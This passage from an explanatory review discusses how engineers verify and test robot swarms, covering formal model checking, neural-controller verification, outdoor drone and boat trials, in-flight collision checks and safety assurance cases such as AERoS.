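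Rare failures remain hard to rule out. If 3,000 runs produce no failures, we can be 95 per cent confident only that the failure rate is below one in a thousand. *Approximate verification of swarm-based systems* (Herd, Luck and colleagues, 2015) recommends combining statistical checking with simulations of individual robots to estimate how likely an emergent behaviour is. This is often the practical choice for a large swarm, but it provides a forecast with a stated margin of error rather than a guarantee.

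### Does a proof about a model apply to robots?

All these results concern models much simpler than a real swarm. The alpha model leaves out slipping wheels, lost messages and uneven radio range. It also leaves out robots whose motors have failed but whose radios still work, the fault that held back whole swarms of e-pucks. The alpha rule is intended for robots whose step is shorter than the distance at which they avoid others, which is in turn shorter than their radio range. The model initially made all three distances equal, as Dixon acknowledges in the slides *Verifying Properties of Robot Swarms* (2015).

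This objection is more serious for successes than for failures. If a model checker reports a failure, engineers can replay it in a detailed simulation, as Dixon's team did, or on robots, and a false alarm only wastes their time. A reported success is reliable only if the model includes everything relevant that the robots might do. Dixon and colleagues therefore propose a cycle in which engineers respond to a failure by deciding whether to change the rule or the model, and to a success by making the model more realistic and checking again. They stop when they judge the model convincing enough.

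Another response is to make the model deliberately too permissive. If a robot may slip, the model can let it end up in any of several squares instead of exactly one. A property that holds for all of these possibilities also holds for the real robot, provided that its true movement is always among them. Meeting that condition still requires measuring how far the robots can slip. This approach also produces more false alarms, because the model includes runs that could never happen.

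Researchers can also model continuous movement instead of using a grid, although the added realism can make the state explosion worse. *Robot Swarms as Hybrid Systems* (2022) combines smooth motion with sudden switches between behaviours. It proved properties in some cases, but found that equivalent ways of writing the same model differed greatly in how well the analysis scaled.

Researchers can also compare the formal result with other evidence. *Autonomous Robotic Swarms*, the study of robots in a public cloakroom, checked whether any robot would enter an area in front of a fire exit that had to stay clear. The team built its formal model from 1,000 simple simulations and 10 more detailed ones, each with five robots. The model checker found a violation, in which a robot entered the area at step 11. Robots also entered the area in five trials with real robots.

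The formal model was built from simulation data, so some agreement between the two was inevitable. The model checker could hardly have found a kind of violation that never occurred in the simulations. The trials with real robots are more independent evidence. They confirmed that the violation occurs, but it lasted longer than in the detailed simulation. On average, at least one robot was in the forbidden zone for 73 of the 200 seconds, compared with 46 seconds in the simulation. More than one robot was in the surrounding buffer zone for 44 seconds, compared with 11.

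Formal methods also differ in what they can express. The survey *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2018) describes a comparison of four formal languages for emergent swarm behaviour, which found that none was sufficient alone. Dixon likewise intends verification to support experiments and simulations, not replace them.

### Verifying neural-network controllers

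A neural network controller has no named behaviours for engineers to translate into a model, and its inputs and outputs vary continuously. *Learning Safe Control for Multi-Robot Systems* (2023), a survey, finds that the main trade-off in verifying these controllers is between formal guarantees and scaling to problems of practical size.

Many methods calculate a reachable set, which contains every position a robot could reach from a range of starting points. If two robots' reachable sets never overlap at the same moment, the robots can't collide. But a simple set can be too large. If a robot may pass an obstacle on either side, the set will cover both routes and everything in between, including the obstacle. The method then reports a possible collision even if both routes are safe.

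*Collision Avoidance Verification of Multiagent Systems with Learned Policies* (2024) presents a method for checking whether robots controlled by neural networks can collide with each other. The method checks the robots in pairs so that it can handle any number of them. Twenty robots form only 190 pairs, and a computer can check many pairs at once. But checking pairs separately is enough only if a third robot nearby does not change how the other two react.

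*LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, 2025) presents a method for verifying groups of neural networks that retain information from earlier moments, as the evolved flocking controller did. The method covers all of linear temporal logic, including G F c. It works for networks and surroundings that functions made of linear pieces can describe, at least approximately.

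Hosseini and colleagues pass ranges of values through the network instead of single values. Suppose a neuron subtracts input b from input a, where a lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3. Its output must lie between 0.1 and 0.5. This technique is fast, but the ranges can be wider than necessary. If a and b always have the same value between 0 and 1, their difference is always 0, yet the calculation gives a range of −1 to 1. They therefore also use a slower, exact method based on optimisation.

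A program can provably always decide whether a property holds for a fixed number of steps. For properties without a time limit, the problem is undecidable in general, but some cases have a short proof that uses an inductive invariant. This is a set of safe states that includes every possible starting state and that the system can never leave in a single step. If engineers find such a set, the program has to check only one step to prove that the system stays safe forever.

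The team tested the method on simulated tasks from two standard reinforcement learning collections, with one or several agents. It was faster than earlier methods in every comparison, by up to a factor of ten, and was the first to verify properties that have no time limit for this kind of system. These tasks are much simpler than a swarm of physical robots, so the results do not show that the method could handle twenty e-pucks with cameras.

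Engineers can also do some of the checking during flight instead of before deployment. *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification* (2026) adapts reachability analysis to the limited computing power and radio links of commercially available drones. The researchers tested the method outdoors in 140 flights across six swarm deployments. Checking during flight can use the drones' current positions, so it does not have to cover every situation that might arise in a mission. But it can warn of a possible collision only shortly beforehand, and it does not predict whether the swarm will complete its task.

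## Trials outdoors with drones and boats

Few researchers test swarms outdoors. Phillips, Tran and Bradley, who flight-tested the collision check in *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification*, examined 330 papers on new swarm methods presented at four robotics and control conferences over the last five years. Only 8 per cent included an outdoor experiment, and only 1 per cent, about three papers, reported flying more than three drones together. They left out journals, where some of the largest outdoor trials appeared, so their count probably understates the total.

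Drone light shows are far larger than swarms of autonomous drones, but a central computer usually plans every path. *A Survey on Swarming With Micro Air Vehicles* (Coppola, McGuire and colleagues, 2020) puts the record for a light show at 2,066 drones. The largest groups numbered in the dozens when drones either made their own decisions or found their positions with their own sensors, and fewer than ten when they did both. Few underwater swarms have reached sustained field operation either, according to *A Comprehensive Review of Bio-Inspired Approaches to Coordination, Communication, and System Architecture* (2026).

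### Flocking rules that allow for braking

Vásárhelyi, Virágh and colleagues flew 30 drones as a flock without central control (*Optimized flocking of autonomous drones in confined environments*, 2018). The team's earlier flock of ten tended to oscillate and could not fly faster than 4 metres a second, because its rules did not properly allow for the drones' limited acceleration.

The new controller keeps the familiar rules of repulsion and alignment but bases alignment on braking distance. A vehicle that brakes at a constant rate a needs a distance r = v²/2a to stop from speed v. Two drones with a distance r left in which to stop approaching each other can therefore safely differ in velocity by up to about

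v = √(2ar)

If the braking deceleration a is 2 metres per second squared, two drones with 4 metres to spare may differ in velocity by up to 4 metres per second, and two with 16 metres to spare by up to 8. When the difference exceeds the limit, each drone adjusts its velocity towards the other's. Doubling the speed quadruples the braking distance, so a fixed alignment range that works for a slow flock can be far too short for a fast one.

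The walls of the arena exist only as coordinates in each drone's computer. A drone near a wall treats the closest point on the wall as another drone flying into the arena, and aligns with that imaginary drone. Obstacles work the same way, except that the imaginary drone flies away from the obstacle. The rules include no attraction between drones, so the flock relies on the walls to keep it together.

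### What tuning added

The controller has 11 adjustable numbers, such as the range of repulsion and the strength of alignment. The team chose them with CMA-ES, one of the evolutionary algorithms that Hasselmann's team later tried on e-pucks. The simulator included one-second message delays, an 80-metre radio range, slow responses to commands, sensor errors and wind. The team made these errors larger than it expected in reality.

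Six scores, each between 0 and 1, measured whether the drones

- flew at the intended speed
- stayed at least 3 metres apart
- stayed inside the walls
- matched their neighbours' direction
- avoided losing contact with all other drones
- formed large groups instead of small ones.

The algorithm multiplied the six scores, so a flock could not easily make up for a serious failure on one by doing well on the others. A flock that scored 1 on five of them but 0.1 on collisions got 0.1 overall, whereas an average would have given it 0.85.

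Each search ran 15,000 ten-minute simulations of 100 drones. The best total scores were 0.92, 0.87 and 0.80 for speeds of 4, 6 and 8 metres a second. When the team simulated the winning settings another 100 times, the average scores fell to 0.81, 0.78 and 0.73, and a few collisions occurred. The first scores were probably too high because the search had scored each candidate on a single run, which favours settings that happened to do well in that run.

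The tuned settings differed from what the designers had expected in two ways. They had thought drones would need strong repulsion at short range, but the search produced gentler repulsion that began further away. It also made alignment between nearby drones strong at almost any distance, but allowed a small difference in velocity that helped the flock turn. In simulations at 4 metres a second, the agreement between neighbours' directions, where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.63 with the old controller to 0.92 with the new one. Because both the rules and the settings changed, the comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from tuning. Vásárhelyi and colleagues still consider tuning part of the design, because a slightly mistuned flock soon fails.

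The search also tended to produce dangerously dense flocks, because drones that fly close together stay in contact and align well, and a few collisions reduced the score only slightly. Before flying, the team therefore strengthened repulsion and alignment by hand and made the walls act more gently from further away. These changes made the flock sparser and more sluggish but lowered the risk of collision.

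### Thirty drones in the air

The 30 drones flew at a single altitude in square arenas with sides of 200 to 260 metres, at 4, 6 and 8 metres a second. Flights lasted 10 to 15 minutes. No drones collided, and the smallest distance between any two stayed between about 5 and 15 metres, although satellite positioning could be off by 2 or 3 metres.

Nobody had programmed the flock's route. In one flight the flock went back and forth along the diagonals of the arena, and in another it circled. When there were obstacles in the way, it split, rejoined and followed a much less regular path. These obstacles were virtual, so the flights tested the avoidance rule in real wind with real motors, but not whether the drones could detect a physical obstacle, such as a tree, with a camera.

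In simulation, every radio message within range arrived after the same delay, but in a typical flight the drones received only 40 to 80 per cent of the messages from others close by. Reception was nearly perfect within 20 metres, and long gaps began to appear beyond 50 metres. Each drone filled the gaps by assuming that its neighbours had kept their last known velocity. The losses did less harm than if they had been spread evenly over all distances, because the most urgent messages come from the closest drones.

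Vásárhelyi and colleagues describe both the simulated and the real flocks as stable, but the two match mostly in general behaviour. The search used 100 simulated drones, the flights used 30 real ones, and the team changed the settings in between. The detailed results also come from flights the team selected to show typical patterns.

The simulations of up to 1,000 drones are even weaker evidence, because the team presents the largest flocks in a video, without statistics. The team also warns that drones at the back of a very large flock press on those facing a wall, much as people do in a crowd. At 32 metres a second, 100 simulated drones averaged 3.5 collisions per run. The collisions disappeared when messages took less than a second and the radio range was long enough, so raising the speed also requires a better radio.

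### A hundred drones with separate destinations

The same group later directly compared simulation and flight numerically. Balázs, Vicsek and colleagues (2023), in *Decentralized traffic management of autonomous drones*, gave each of 100 drones its own series of destinations within a circle 125 metres in radius. The drones had to get past each other instead of travelling together, which makes the task traffic rather than flocking. They flew in two layers, and each drone broadcast its position, velocity and destination ten times a second.

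The average speed of progress towards the destinations was 3.57 metres a second in flight and 3.52 in a simulation with the same settings, a difference of less than 2 per cent. The close match is good evidence that the simulator is accurate, but the team probably ran the simulation after the flight rather than as a forecast, since it used 97 drones, the number whose flight logs they recovered.

No drones collided, but some came within the 3-metre safety distance, and the closest pair were 1.5 metres apart. Balázs and colleagues advise anyone repeating the flight to allow for a larger reality gap and keep the drones further apart. Predicting the average speed accurately gives little assurance about these close approaches, because they take up a tiny part of the flight and hardly affect the average.

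Their simulations of larger swarms show the same difference. With 5,000 drones instead of 100, at the same density, the swarm progressed just as fast, but drones came within 3 metres of each other about 270 times as often. Since there were only 50 times as many drones, the risk for each one was about five times as high.

### Evolved networks on open water

People wrote the drones' rules, and evolution set only the parameter values. Duarte, Costa and colleagues (2016), in *Evolution of Collective Behaviors for a Real Swarm of Aquatic Surface Robots*, instead evolved entire neural networks and ran them on up to ten small boats in Lisbon. Each boat was 60 centimetres long, cost about 300 euros and could travel at 1.7 metres a second. It found its position by GPS and broadcast it every second to boats within about 40 metres.

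The simulator represented the boats as discs and left out the physics of water. The team had measured how one real boat moved at different motor settings and fitted the simulated motion to those measurements. They varied the number of boats from five to ten, their starting positions and their top speed from run to run, and added sensor errors and a current to each run.

Every task had its own score, which the algorithm multiplied by a safety factor

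S = 0.1 + 0.9 × (smallest distance between two boats) / 3

with distances above 3 metres counted as 3. If two boats came within 1 metre of each other at any point, S was 0.4 and the group lost 60 per cent of its score.

The team ran ten searches per task and selected the three best controllers for trials. They then started the simulated boats from the same positions as the real ones. The main trials used eight boats, in winds of 15 to 40 kilometres an hour and with drift twice as fast as in the simulator.

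| Task | In simulation | On the water |
|---|---|---|
| Homing: travel to a series of points | Stayed about 10 m from each point | About the same |
| Dispersion: keep 20 m from the nearest boat | Off by about 1 m | Off by 2 m with the best controller, considerably more with the other two |
| Clustering: form one group | Depended on starting positions | One controller did better, one worse, one about the same |
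| Monitoring: keep passing over an area of 10,000 m² | Covered less | Covered significantly more |

Duarte and colleagues conclude that performance was similar to simulation. This is fair for homing, but for dispersion and monitoring, whether the forecast was good enough depends on its purpose. The best dispersion controller made twice the predicted error, which is still small compared with a target of 20 metres. The monitoring result was better than predicted because some real boats were up to 20 per cent faster than the simulated ones.

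The three dispersion controllers performed about equally well in simulation, but one was clearly better on the water. The simulated boats held their positions by turning in small, slow circles, while the real boats made larger circles and moved away from their positions.

The swarm coped well with changes in its size. During a 15-minute monitoring trial, the researchers removed four of the eight boats and later added two, and coverage fell and rose roughly in proportion to the number of boats. Motors also stopped temporarily in many trials, leaving boats stationary or circling, but this did not spoil the group's performance. In contrast, a stalled robot had badly delayed the e-pucks on their way to a beacon. The boats probably avoided this problem because they move away from their neighbours when spreading out or monitoring an area, so a stalled boat does not hold the others back. The team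 did not deliberately disable motors to test this.

Finally, the boats carried out a complete mission to measure water temperature. They travelled to an area together, spread out, monitored it, gathered and returned. A timer switched them from one evolved controller to the next.

### Why networks worked on boats but not on e-pucks

These results seem to contradict the indoor trials, in which evolved networks did only marginally better than random driving on real e-pucks. The search algorithm can't explain the difference, because Duarte's team used NEAT, one of the algorithms that failed indoors. Duarte and colleagues credit the transfer partly to noise and varied starting conditions, but Hasselmann's team had used both, so noise is not a sufficient explanation either. The boats' simulator also varied other conditions, such as top speed and the number of robots, which may have helped, but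 Duarte's team did not evolve controllers without this variation for comparison.

Density is a more promising explanation. Twenty e-pucks shared 4.91 square metres, which gave each one a square with sides about seven times its own width. Eight boats monitored 10,000 square metres, which gave each one a square with sides about 59 times its own length. The e-pucks also had walls to get stuck against, and several of their missions required them to crowd together. The boats had no physical walls nearby and lost points for coming within 3 metres of each other, so they avoided the contacts that the e-puck simulator modelled badly.

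Sensing was probably easier to simulate as well. The boats calculated their neighbours' distance and direction from GPS positions, using the same code in simulation and on the water, but an e-puck's infrared readings vary from one sensor to the next. The boats' tasks also made errors easy to correct. A boat that turns too far on its way to a waypoint can correct its course at the next reading, whereas an e-puck stuck against a wall may stay there for the rest of the trial.

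Part of the contrast comes from how the two teams chose their controllers. Duarte's team tested controllers from only the best three of ten searches, while Hasselmann's team tested the result of every search. The boat trials also had no random or hand-written controller for comparison, so a network could look successful just because the task was easy.

These explanations are conjecture, because nobody has changed the conditions one at a time. Putting the boats in a crowded harbour, or the e-pucks in a much larger arena, would directly test the density explanation. The dispersion trials offer slight evidence of overfitting, because the networks transferred worst where they relied on a detail of the simulated boats' motion.

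The drone flock does not settle the question. People wrote the flock's rules, which had 11 tuned parameters, while the e-puck networks had 50 or more weights. In this respect, the flock is closer to modular design than to neuro-evolution.

### Checking for collisions during flight

A swarm can also fly with a separate safety program that stops the drones when its main controller makes a mistake. Phillips and colleagues tested such a program on eight drones. Every half second, each drone does the following:

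1. It estimates its own position and velocity, allowing for GPS error.
2. It calculates a box that should contain every position it could reach in the next four seconds.
3. It broadcasts the box to the others.
4. It compares its own box with each one it receives. If two boxes overlap, it brakes and hovers until an operator gives the all-clear.

A drone flying in a straight line at 10 metres a second covers 40 metres in four seconds. With a position error of 1.5 metres either way, its box is at least 43 metres long. If two such drones fly straight at each other, their boxes start to overlap when the drones are 83 metres apart, about four seconds before they would meet.

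The first box is roughly calculated and usually too big. The program then divides the four seconds into shorter steps, which gives a tighter box, and repeats this while time allows. In one example, two drones' boxes overlapped after 1 millisecond of calculation but not after 50. Even a tight box covers the whole four seconds, so two drones that would pass through the same place at different times can still set off the alarm.

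To test the program, the operators ordered all the drones to fly to the same point, as a faulty swarm controller might. The program detected all 140 forced collisions, on average 3.2 seconds before they would have happened.

The team had to make several corrections to get that far. The original Python program was too slow for the drones' small computers, and a central checker was too unreliable over their radios. In the first outdoor flights, calculations with a limit of 5 milliseconds took up to 16, because the program started another round of refinement whenever any time was left. After the team made it predict how long the next round would take, the longest calculation took 5.3 milliseconds.

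Radio communication caused more trouble than onboard computing. The team's simulator assumed perfect communication, but outdoors about 40 per cent of messages never arrived. In the second set of flights, the slowest messages took 1.9 to 2.8 seconds, about half or more of the four seconds that a box covers. In one flight, two of the eight drones had much more variable delays than the others, although all eight had the same hardware and software. By the team's calculation, each drone's processor could check the boxes from nearly 4,000 drones, but the radio network would fail long before a swarm reached that size.

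Repetition compensates for some of the losses. If each message has a 40 per cent chance of being lost, the chance that at least one of five arrives is

1 − 0.4⁵ ≈ 0.99

This assumes that losses are independent, but radio losses often come in bursts, and Vásárhelyi's team had found that outages became longer as well as more frequent with distance. An outage of a little over two seconds could block all five messages. The boxes also depend on a simple model that predicts the drone's position from its current velocity, so a sudden acceleration or a strong gust could carry the drone out of its box before the next update. The method is useful as a last safeguard, but its guarantee depends on the radio and the motion model.

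### How much a successful trial proves

One successful flight is enough to show that a behaviour can work outside a simulator. Trials are also useful for revealing problems that nobody had thought to simulate. *Census-Based Population Autonomy For Distributed Robotic Teaming* (Paine, Bizyaeva and Benjamin, 2025) describes a trial in which seven small boats protected a larger one on the Charles River in Massachusetts. The boats decided among themselves which should patrol, which should save their batteries and which should intercept intruders. Partway through, they had to make an emergency manoeuvre to avoid other river traffic.

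The boats' computers also fell behind schedule when six or more collision-avoidance behaviours were active at once. This happened only during launch and recovery, when all the boats were within 25 metres of each other. Every real mission includes launch and recovery, but a trial that starts recording once the robots are in place would miss these delays.

Success rates are harder to establish. In all five intrusions on the Charles River, the boats best placed to intercept did so, matching a central planner, but five successes out of five are consistent with a failure rate as high as 45 per cent. The collision check made 140 detections out of 140, yet its true failure rate could still be about 2 per cent, or higher if the attempts were not independent, as when several drones converge in the same flight.

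Trials also test a swarm only at the size used and in the conditions on the day. A safe flight with 100 drones is little evidence that 5,000 would fly safely, because each drone's risk of a close approach rose with the size of the swarm in Balázs's simulations.

Most of these swarms, including Vásárhelyi's, Balázs's and Phillips's drones and Duarte's boats, also relied on satellite positions that the robots sent to each other by radio. Short trials seldom expose the weakness of this design. Spare robots can make up for one with a faulty receiver, but not for interference that affects every receiver at once. To find out what a swarm would do then, researchers would have to cut off the satellite signal or the radio on purpose, preferably with the robots far apart.

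## Combining the evidence into a case for safe deployment

No single kind of evidence can establish that a swarm is safe. Proofs leave out walls and broken motors, simulators model friction inaccurately, and outdoor trials are few and short. Engineers who build other safety-critical systems combine their evidence in an assurance case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Swarm researchers have started to adapt assurance cases, although some engineers doubt that they can work for a swarm.

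### Is a dependable swarm a contradiction in terms?

Engineers usually make a system dependable by tracing each required function to the part that performs it and then checking that part. They cannot do this for a swarm's collective behaviour, because no part contains the code for it. In *Towards the Application of Swarm Intelligence in Safety Critical Systems*, Winfield, Harper and Nembrini still argue that a system that relies on emergence should in principle be no harder to validate than any other complex distributed system. They add that robots with few rules are easier to analyse for faults, and that a swarm has no central part that can bring down the whole system. They concede that most of the tools for assuring a swarm did not yet exist.

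The robots in a swarm usually share one controller, so a programming mistake affects all of them at once, even though the swarm has no central part.

Winfield and colleagues trace unwanted behaviour to random hardware faults and design errors. They argue that a design error in the swarm as a whole can only be an error in the specification, because the group's behaviour is not written down anywhere else. The specification must therefore have no contradictions or gaps. But this overlooks another kind of error, which is wrongly expecting the robots' instructions to produce the specified behaviour. The designers of the alpha rule made this mistake. Their group specification, to stay connected, was sensible, and the robots followed their instructions correctly, but the swarm could still split.

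Winfield and colleagues define safety as "not doing the wrong thing", which requires different evidence from showing that a swarm does the right thing. An engineer can show that a wanted behaviour occurs by looking for one definite outcome and counting successes. Ruling out unwanted behaviour requires a list of the possibilities, then evidence that covers rare conditions as well as typical ones. Both kinds of evidence are needed, because a swarm running a cloakroom could return every coat and still block the fire exit, while one that never leaves its charging station is safe but useless.

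Even success can be hard to define. Winfield and colleagues point out that robots often cannot tell when they have finished. If they keep running after gathering objects into a cluster, they may break it up and build another elsewhere. Anyone claiming success therefore needs to state when, or for how long, the result must hold.

### Why the usual engineering sequence fits poorly

Most standards for autonomous systems assume that engineers follow the V model. They first work from requirements for the whole system down to the design of each part, then from testing the parts up to testing the whole. In *AERoS*, Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2023) consider this sequence unlikely to suit systems with emergent behaviour.

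The V model works best when engineers can divide a requirement among the parts, as they can with some requirements for swarms. If no robot may enter the area in front of a fire exit, it is enough for each robot to stay out. But engineers cannot divide a rule that fewer than 10 per cent of the robots may stand still at once, because whether one robot may stop depends on how many others are standing still.

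Testing a single robot provides little evidence about such a rule. The first informative test is running the whole swarm, which happens late in the V model. That test may show that the robots need different rules, or reveal a hazard missing from the requirements. Abeywickrama and colleagues instead propose AERoS, an iterative process in which engineers collect safety evidence while they design the swarm and return to earlier stages when they find a problem.

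### AERoS in a public cloakroom

The team adapted AERoS, a six-stage process, from AMLAS, the University of York's guidance on the safety of machine-learning components. Their example is a swarm that stores and returns coats at events with 50 to 10,000 people.

In the first stage, engineers set the scope by describing the building, the robots and the expected benefits, and identify hazards such as a blocked passage. They also trace how a fault in one robot could affect its neighbours and grow into a hazard for the group. This produces safety requirements that do not depend on how the swarm is programmed.

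In the second stage, the engineers turn these requirements into numbers. The team gives more than twenty examples, including these:

| Type | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Performance | Less than one collision a day at over 0.5 m/s, when nothing is faulty |
| Adaptability | Fewer than 10% of robots stationary outside the delivery area at any time |
| Adaptability with faults | Less than a 10% increase in stationary robots when half the swarm has motor faults in half its wheels |
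| Human safety | Speed below 0.25 m/s within 3 m of a member of the public |
| Human safety | Fewer than 10 approaches within 2 m of a person in 1,000 s, counted across the swarm |
| Environment | Normal performance on slopes of up to 20 degrees |

A robot counts as stationary if it has not moved for more than 10 seconds. A safety engineer reviewed the requirements, and the team checked all but one of them in a detailed simulation of a laboratory 4 metres square.

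A requirement can include numbers and still be impractical. One requirement limits the percentage of robots that may be stationary. One robot is 20 per cent of a swarm of five, so none may ever stop, while a swarm of 20 may have one stationary robot. If handing over a coat counts as an approach, the limit on approaches would let the swarm serve only about 32 people an hour. Another requirement allows less than a 0.1 per cent increase in high-speed collisions when a tenth of the robots lose communication. If such collisions happen at random about once a day, it would take roughly eight million days of operation with the fault, and as many without it, to distinguish an increase that small from chance. Engineers could correct all of these requirements in a later round, but only if they noticed the problems.

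The third stage determines what data the engineers need. Simulations must include slopes and communication faults, with trials spread evenly across surroundings and types of failure so that easy cases don't dominate. A box counts as delivered only if all four of its feet are in the delivery zone and no robot is touching it. The engineers choose separate measurements for performance, such as the delivery rate, and for safety, such as crowding and speed, which helps to stop a good delivery rate from hiding unsafe behaviour.

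The engineers create the controller only in the fourth stage. They can write it by hand, base it on an animal's behaviour or evolve it. They test it against the performance measurements and record the reasons for their choices.

In the fifth stage, Abeywickrama and colleagues verify each safety requirement with a method suited to it. They recommend simulation or physical tests for motor faults, because it is hard to model formally how a robot moves with a broken wheel. They prefer a probabilistic state-machine model for the limit on stationary robots, because it can estimate how long robots stay in each state.

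In the last stage, engineers move the swarm to its real setting. They first write down how they expect its behaviour to differ from the tests, then try it in realistic conditions with a way to shut down every robot. For the cloakroom, the trial might take place in a controlled storage area where the robots can't get in the way of emergency services.

At every stage, the engineers also complete a template in Goal Structuring Notation, which uses diagrams to link claims to their evidence. One branch might start with the claim that the swarm does not obstruct people. The narrower claim about stationary robots would sit below it, followed by the results from the formal model and the simulations with motor faults. The branch would also state assumptions, such as that the floor is dry. The completed templates from all six stages form the safety case.

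This structure makes gaps easier to find, because a claim with no evidence below it stands out. But AERoS does not specify how much evidence is enough. Abeywickrama and colleagues show the template for the first stage only and leave a worked example of the whole process to future work.

### Four versions of the same swarm

Many of the same researchers applied part of this process to the small cloakroom in *Autonomous Robotic Swarms*, where robots strayed in front of a fire exit. In their "corroborative" approach, engineers compare results from a formal model of the group, a simple simulation, a detailed simulation and real robots. In each 200-second trial, five robots searched an arena 3.7 metres square for three carriers, the platforms that hold the coats.

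The team tested two of the cloakroom's safety requirements, the fire-exit rule and the 10 per cent limit on stationary robots. The fire-exit rule allowed no robots in a red zone of 85 by 185 centimetres and no more than one at a time in an amber zone extending 50 centimetres around it.

The simple simulation assumed that robots recognised every object correctly, and it removed carriers after delivery. The detailed simulation included friction and collisions, left delivered carriers in place and ran the same code as the real robots. The team used the formal model to check about 55 properties. The table shows how long robots spent in the two zones.

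| Level | Trials | Any robot in red zone | More than one in amber zone | One robot in amber zone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple simulation, through the formal model | 1,000 | 14 s | not reported | not reported |
| Detailed simulation | 10 | 46 s | 11 s | 31 s |
| Real robots | 5 | 73 s | 44 s | 80 s |

The levels gave different results for how badly the swarm broke the fire-exit rule. In the simple simulation, robots spent about a fifth as long in the red zone as the real robots did. The 14-second figure may not be fully comparable, because the team averaged 1,000 trials before building the model. The team attributes the differences to small inaccuracies that build up during a trial and to variation in how each version handled random movement, collision avoidance and positioning.

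The measurements with real robots are also uncertain. The team ran only five trials and does not report how much the results varied. The tracking cameras sometimes lost a robot, for example when it was under a carrier, and the longest gap was 22.8 seconds.

A much simpler calculation would have predicted the violation. The red zone covers about 11.5 per cent of the floor. If five robots wander evenly over the whole arena, the chance that at least one of them is in the red zone at a given moment is

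1 − (1 − 0.115)⁵ ≈ 0.46

This amounts to about 91 of the 200 seconds. The real robots spent somewhat less time there, and they had started on the opposite side of the arena. The researchers chose their requirements to study behaviour they thought nobody could predict from the controllers alone. Here, the controller and a floor plan were enough to predict it, because the robots moved at random and had no instruction to avoid the exit.

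In the simple simulation, the swarm also broke the limit on stationary robots. Any swarm of five would break this limit if a single robot stopped for too long outside the delivery area. The team did not test the limit on real robots. The formal model also showed that the simulated robots spent more time avoiding collisions than searching, picking up or delivering. In the worst case, the robots could keep making way for each other and never finish the task.

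The comparison led to one completed change. The first version of the simple simulation had no separate state for delivering a carrier, so a robot that had picked one up immediately started searching again. The designers added a delivery state after feedback from the verification engineers. Other changes are only proposals, including a radio beacon that keeps robots away from the exit, a rule that spreads the robots out more, and random time limits on avoidance. The team would then repeat the comparison to check whether the swarm meets its requirements.

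Running five robots for a few minutes with no people present is very different from running a cloakroom that serves thousands. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), which reviews the corroborative approach for teams of humans and robots, lists scaling the approach beyond narrowly defined tasks as an open problem.

### Ten questions before deployment

*A checklist for safe robot swarms* (Hunt and Hauert, 2020) proposes ten questions that engineers should answer before deploying a swarm. The first four are whether the use is ethical, whether it is legal, whether anyone can analyse a failure, and whether users can prevent unwanted behaviour. The other six cover physical harm, unsafe behaviour and security, with one question on each for individual robots and one for the swarm.

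The example is an imaginary swarm of 100 small floating "bubblebots" that spread out over a harbour and light up to show where the water is polluted. Two of the questions bear most directly on prediction:

- **Can the emergent behaviour cause physical harm?** The bubblebots might gather in one place and damage boats, or distract animals from feeding. This could happen even if every robot worked properly.
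- **Can a failure of the emergent behaviour make operation unsafe?** The swarm might miss pollution or raise a false alarm.

Hunt and Hauert suggest an algorithm that prevents dense crowding. They also suggest starting with pollutants that are not safety-critical and that a person can easily check. For dangerous pollutants, they call for formal verification or thorough testing, perhaps with an approval process like the one for medicines.

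Safeguards that address different questions can conflict. When an operator broadcasts a stop message, the bubblebots all travel to one part of the harbour for collection, creating the kind of crowding that another safeguard is meant to prevent. Engineers would have to predict how the two safeguards interact, because testing each one separately would not reveal the conflict.

Hunt and Hauert recommend a recorder, like an aircraft's black box, so that investigators can reconstruct what happened when a prediction fails. They also consider attackers who add hostile robots or plant fake pollutants, so a prediction for ordinary conditions is not enough. Bubblebots are meant to switch themselves off when they develop a fault, but they can do this only if they detect it.

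Hunt and Hauert do not say what counts as a satisfactory answer, and they describe their own assessment as incomplete. *On the ethical governance of swarm robotic systems in the real world* (Winfield, Swana and colleagues, 2025) builds the questions into a plan for the swarm's whole working life. Before deployment, the swarm has to pass simulation trials, trials with real robots and the operators' control system, and verification of both the single robot and the group. During a probationary period after deployment, a governance board monitors the swarm closely and can order changes. The board ends this period once unexpected behaviour is infrequent enough, and reinstates it after a serious accident.

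Probation provides evidence from the swarm's actual surroundings, which no earlier test can fully reproduce. Winfield and colleagues do not specify how infrequent unexpected events must be. If 100 days pass without one, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as one every 33 days. The board would also have little experience to draw on, because Winfield and colleagues knew of no commercial swarm in operation when they wrote the paper.

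### Standards and certification

None of the standards that these researchers discuss sets a test for emergent behaviour. According to Abeywickrama and colleagues, the international safety standards for service and industrial robots cover individual robots but not swarms, and the newer guidance on machine learning that they reviewed does not address swarms either.

The British standard BS 8611:2023 explains how to assess the ethical risks of a robot. Winfield and colleagues apply it to swarms by considering the risks of each robot and of the group. The standard is guidance rather than a code of practice, and the result of an assessment depends on how well the assessors imagine what could go wrong. Winfield and colleagues expect the European Union's AI Act to cover swarms and to classify some as high-risk.

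Regulators have said more about the kinds of evidence they want than about how much. *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* (2025) reports on a workshop with six regulatory and assurance bodies. Participants called for a mixture of simulation, physical tests and real-world trials, and for reference assurance cases that developers could use as models. The workshop focused on inspection robots, not swarms.

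Researchers still considered the main problem unsolved in 2026. *Designing Trustworthy Robot Swarms for Real-World Applications* (Hauert, 2026) lists systematic methods for engineering and validating emergent behaviour among the work still to be done. *Temperament Engineering* (Hunt, 2026) proposes swarms that mix bolder and more cautious robots, and Hunt writes that where such robots end up "resists accurate top-down prediction". Hunt recommends simulating increasingly complete scenarios, up to a rehearsal of the whole mission.

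Civil aviation has numerical safety targets, though they are not specific to swarms. *A Safety-Driven Architectural Framework for Fail-Operational Drone Swarms in Critical Missions* (Giacomossi, Yigit and colleagues, 2026) applies them to search-and-rescue drones that fly beyond the operator's sight. An uncontrolled crash must happen less than once in 10 million flight hours. Demonstrating this by trials alone would take about 30 million flight hours without a crash, or 34 years of continuous flight by 100 drones.

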